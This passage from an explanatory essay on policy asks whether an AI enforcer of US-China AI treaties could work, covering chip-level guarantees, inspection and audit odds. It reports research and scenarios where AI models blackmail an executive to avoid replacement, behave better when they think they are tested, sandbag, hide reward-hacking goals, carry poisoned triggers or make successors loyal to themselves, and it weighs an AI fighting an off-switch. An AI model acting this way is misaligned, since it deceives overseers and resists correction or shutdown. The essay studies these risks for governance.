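5. The owner must install a signed update every few months, or the processor stops the AI chip from working.

Such a chip might not be able to detect whether it is flying a drone at all, let alone whether the drone is delivering packages or bombs. The danger often lies in what someone does with the result of a calculation, which the chip never detects.

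Rivals would also have to trust the device. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) note that people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of deliberately weakening encryption standards. They suggest that rivals could design the device together and justify every choice to each other. Alternatively, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different results. Each bloc could also build the enclosures for the other's chips, so the builder would want them to be hard to open.

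Inspectors would then test a sample of the finished devices. If they examined one in every 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, but only about a 10% chance of catching a batch of 100. A hundred devices would be too few to train a leading model in secret, but a thief might need to break only one to copy a powerful model out of the system.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the device is feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure and to support only simpler rules. As of April 2025, the security features on AI chips did not support jobs spread across several chips. The enclosure is probably the hardest part, because engineers can sometimes prove that software works but can't do the same for a physical barrier. Governments would also have to track all the powerful chips made without the device.

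### Balance of power or sovereignty

Aarne and Petrie describe two kinds of guarantee that such chips might support:

| | Balance of power guarantee | Sovereignty guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| What it promises | No major state gets far ahead in AI | A leading state's AI will not threaten other states' security |
| How chips might help | Limit training, or require other states' consent to large training runs | Check that military AI refuses to attack, and that research AI is not working on banned weapons |
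| Who would prefer it | States that are behind | The state that is ahead |
| Main weakness | The leader gives up a large advantage | Nobody can list every dangerous technology in advance |

A guarantee of the balance of power addresses the cause of the commitment problem, which is a shift in power. If neither side's chance of winning a war changes much, Powell's condition is not met, and the two sides can keep a bargain without an enforcer. The Tokugawa shoguns did something similar by restricting the castles lords could build and the marriages they could arrange.

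Limits on computation would not keep the balance between rivals fixed, however. Researchers keep finding ways to get better results from the same chips, and a country with more chips could use its AI to find these improvements faster. States could go further and share their best models, pool their most advanced work in one project, or let each bloc switch off much of the other's AI. The last option would give a state falling behind some leverage to make the leader slow down or share.

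Under a sovereignty guarantee, the leader would keep most of its gains but promise, for instance, not to build missile defences good enough to make other countries' nuclear weapons useless. But a new kind of weapon might have the same effect, and inspectors would have to watch the country's entire research effort to rule that out. This might be less absurd than it sounds if AIs on monitored chips did most of the research, but it would still be very intrusive.

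The other states might be too weak to object by the time such a weapon appeared, so they have reason to demand a balance-of-power guarantee early, while the leader has reason to offer only a sovereignty guarantee. An enforcer could hold the states to either guarantee, but they would have to choose one before writing its rules.

### Does the AI serve the treaty?

Each rival would want to know that the enforcer followed the agreed rules and did not secretly serve one of the others. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on whether states can verify it.

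In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a secret goal in an AI model. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the goal was. Three found it, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not.

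This result favours a joint project, since all the parties could have full access. But a joint project would also give each party a chance to tamper with the training. In another 2025 experiment, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted a hidden trigger in models of several sizes by adding about 250 doctored documents to their training data. The trigger only made the models write gibberish. A secret loyalty to one government would presumably be harder to plant, but a government would put far more effort into it.

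Suppose a state thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival has captured the enforcer, and that an audit would detect three quarters of such cases and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the state's estimate falls to 20%, the most that a state in the oilfield model could tolerate. A state that started at 10% would end below 3%. These numbers are illustrative. An imperfect audit can therefore be enough for states that already somewhat trust each other, but bitter enemies would need a much better one.

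Auditors must also consider that an AI may behave differently when it knows they are watching. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put models from several companies to work at a fictional firm, where they learned that an executive planned to replace them and was hiding an affair. Many blackmailed the executive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did so in 55% of the cases where it wrote that the situation was real, but in under 7% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. Some models acknowledged that blackmail was wrong and did it anyway. Newer models are better at recognising tests, which makes their good behaviour in a test harder to interpret.

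The situation was artificial, and nobody had trained the models to enforce a treaty. Still, governments could not rely on an enforcer's own account of what it would do. They would have to observe its behavior in situations it took to be real, and the most important one, a breach by a great power, would be almost impossible to stage convincingly.

### Looking for a hidden rival

An honest enforcer might still fail if one of the parties secretly built an AI to match it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence soon, sets out what inspectors would need to do in its *Summary* (2026). They would track where advanced chips are, verify that nobody is using them for large-scale training, and certify tests of what models can do. The simplest method is to send people to data centres to count chips and look for signs of tampering.

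The Cold War offers an encouraging precedent. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, according to Uppsala University (2026). Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. An AI model is harder to track than a missile, which needs a large truck, because the model's weights fit on a few hard drives. Inspectors can more easily watch for the chips needed to train or run a powerful model.

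A country might also claim to have lost some chips that it had really sent to a secret data centre. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could need a regularly renewed licence to keep working, so that other states could insist on cutting off the missing ones. This would not help with older chips that lack this feature.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes combining chip tracking with a ban on dangerous AI research, under a coalition led by the United States and China. The research ban looks harder to verify than the chip tracking, because a few people can develop a new idea without a large data center. They would need one to turn the idea into a powerful system, but if the idea were good enough, the data center might be smaller than the ones inspectors were looking for.

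Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argue that the two countries needn't wait for new technology because they could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. Auditors could start much sooner than engineers could replace the world's chips. They would find it harder to audit a government project outside those companies, although the project would probably need to take chips and researchers from somewhere.

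The faster AI improves, the fewer resources a hidden project would need to overtake the enforcer. If the enforcer stayed far ahead, it could ignore a small secret data centre. But if a few months of AI-driven research there could produce a stronger system, the states would have to either find every such centre in time or let the enforcer keep improving itself, which would make it harder to control.

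### Will later versions keep the rules?

Even a well-designed enforcer would need repairs and improvements. *AI 2027* describes how making them could go wrong. In the story, a company asks Agent-4, an AI that is better at research than any human, to build its successor, Agent-5, to follow the company's rules. Agent-4 plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 instead. It works well on most tasks so that the company keeps trusting it, but deliberately does poor work on the small part of safety research that might expose it.

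Real models have done something similar on a small scale. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Apollo Research, a British group that tests AI systems for deception, gave models an arithmetic test along with documents saying that developers would remove their arithmetic skills if they scored above 50%. Several models deliberately underperformed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so even when its instructions gave it no goal to protect, apparently so it could remain helpful. Governments that let an enforcer help build its replacement would need other ways to check its work, even if its motives seemed good.

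They would also need a way to approve changes. Aarne and Petrie propose that chips accept new rules only if all the participating states, or a large majority, have signed them. The new rules would expire after a time, and a basic set would apply if the states could not agree on replacements.

If every state had to sign each update, none could change the rules alone. But a state that secretly discovered how to break the restrictions on its own chips could refuse to sign the update that repaired the flaw, and remain the only state free of the rules. If a majority could approve updates, it could repair the flaw over that state's objection, but it could also rewrite the rules against a state that had done nothing wrong. The Soviet Union feared such a majority in 1946.

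### An enforcer with interests of its own

Even if the rivals keep each other from controlling the enforcer, it might have goals of its own. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model of war to conflict between humans and an AI with different goals. Such an AI would still lose something by fighting, so it might prefer a settlement, but Goldstein thinks the usual obstacles to a settlement would be especially large.

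People and AIs would probably disagree about who would win a war between them. Nobody has fought such a war, and AI abilities are hard to measure. Scores on a multiple-choice exam, for example, are weak evidence of how an AI would perform in a war. Many people might also be so sure that AI will remain obedient that they would not consider bargaining with it.

AI systems can also become much more powerful quickly, sometimes in sudden jumps, so people could not count on them to keep today's bargain. Some of the most important things to bargain over, such as whether an AI may improve itself and whether people can switch it off, would shift power. With the oilfield numbers, patient rivals can't settle peacefully over a concession that changes the odds of winning by more than 25 percentage points. If an off-switch reduced an AI's chance of defeating the states from 60% to 20%, the AI would rather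 fight than accept it.

An enforcer's off-switch would also create problems among the states. If any one of them could use it, a cheater could switch off the enforcer before breaking the treaty. If all of them had to agree, a state that had captured the enforcer could keep it running. Requiring a majority would reduce both dangers, but a majority could then switch it off and attack the rest.

Goldstein suggests that people limit how fast AI improves, measure its abilities better, and design AIs that analyse information in similar ways to people. He also suggests giving AIs a part in democratic politics, so they can pursue their goals peacefully. This last idea fits an AI overseer badly, because an overseer that commanded all the weapons would not need to win votes to get what it wanted.

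His analysis covers AIs about as powerful as people. He excludes much stronger ones because they would lose so little in a war that there would be almost nothing to bargain over. An AI overseer would start out about as powerful as people and, if it worked as planned, become much stronger. People would have to settle any conflict with it while they still had bargaining power. The checks on its loyalty matter so much because there would be no conflict to settle if it wanted only to apply the treaty.

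### Better than which alternative?

*Freeing Thucydides* replies that rivals need only prefer the enforcer to war or to falling hopelessly behind. That is a good reply if those are the only choices. In the oilfield model, a state that expects 0.4 from war will accept up to a 20% chance of capture, but one that expects to be left with 0.16 will accept up to 68%.

The leading state, however, will refuse an equal split even from a perfect enforcer if it can expect 0.64 by waiting. It will accept an offer of 0.75 from the others only if it thinks the chance of capture is below about 15%. In *AI 2027*, too, China's arms control proposals fail while the United States is ahead.

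The rivals may also have a better alternative to an AI enforcer than war. Suppose, for illustration, that two evenly matched states could keep their armies, inspect each other's AI projects, and each end up with 0.45 after paying for both. Each would then tolerate at most a 10% chance that the enforcer was working for the other. The better an ordinary agreement works, the more reliable an AI overseer would have to be to improve on it.

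Some of the people who imagined Consensus-1 now recommend an ordinary agreement. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from Kokotajlo's team in which the United States and China agree to ban runaway AI development and verify each other's compliance. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of within a few years, and people can reverse course along the way. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the plan's call for a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries would advance slowly and safely. *Freeing Thucydides*, by contrast, expects the parties to prefer a permanent settlement. But if they are unsure whether the enforcer is loyal, they have good reason to want a settlement they can undo.

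### What governments say

No major government has proposed handing its weapons to an AI. The American plan for AI, published in July 2025, describes the country as in a race for "global dominance", according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that China wants to build alternative institutions for governing AI. An enforcer acceptable to both countries would not fit either ambition very well.

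However, they have begun to talk about the risks. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, wrote beforehand that nobody should expect the first meeting to produce a treaty, but that recent cases of AI systems going out of control made the timing critical.

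Presidents Biden and Xi had already affirmed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi has since discussed AI with President Trump in Beijing. According to an account from Fudan University in Shanghai, the value of those talks lies in continued dialogue and a shared understanding of basic limits, not in immediate breakthroughs.

The 2024 statement covers only nuclear weapons, but a similar requirement for all military force would rule out an AI overseer. Consensus-1 was supposed to enforce its treaty regardless of later orders. It could not do that if it always needed a human's approval to use force, because that person could refuse to punish an ally. Treaty-following agents are easier to reconcile with human control because they can refuse orders but don't give any.

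The two governments may find it easier to agree on what to inspect. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, both worry about highly autonomous systems that their operators can't control. South Korea's rules and a Chinese technical framework both set the threshold for the most advanced AI at around 10²⁶ computing operations, which specially equipped chips could count. Industry support is also growing. Choussat and Khoja report that in July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request.

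### Agreements without a supreme enforcer

If states can inspect each other's chips and their AI agents refuse to break treaties, they may not need an overseer. Each side could keep the power to punish the other and use it only after a breach. Aarne and Petrie analyse this with a simple model of two blocs. As long as both keep an agreement, the present balance lasts. If one breaks it, the race restarts with that bloc ahead, but the risk of a catastrophe that ruins both also returns.

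In a simplified version, suppose winning the race is worth 1.5 times as much as the present balance, and losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing. A bloc that breaks the agreement first has a 75% chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Before allowing for catastrophe, breaking the agreement is then worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 times the present balance, so the bloc will keep the agreement if it thinks the risk of catastrophe is above about 11%. This threshold rises to about 33% if winning is worth twice the present balance, or to about 26% if winning is still worth 1.5 times the present balance but the first to break the agreement has a 90% chance of winning.

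The agreement therefore depends heavily on how large a lead a cheater could build before the other side noticed. Aarne and Petrie think this favours agreements in which chips only report on what they are doing. If one side cheats, the other can stop complying the same day. If chips enforced the rules by themselves, the honest side might need time to remove the restrictions on its own chips while the cheater extended its lead.

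Other devices would let weaker states enforce a stronger state's promises. Davidson, in *Tom Davidson's Shortform*, suggests that American allies could have kill switches for data centres in the United States. If Washington promised to share its AI and then cut the allies off, they could destroy the data centres. This resembles the escrow that Patell and Guest propose and has a similar weakness, because allies who depended on American protection might be afraid to use the switches.

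None of this would work if a state could win decisively before anyone had time to respond. A report of the attack would come too late, and the attacker might already have disabled the kill switch. Aarne and Petrie argue that if governments came to believe such a victory was possible, rules built into the chips would be safer than inspection alone, because even a brief breach could be fatal. In April 2025 they thought it implausible that anyone could win within a few hours.
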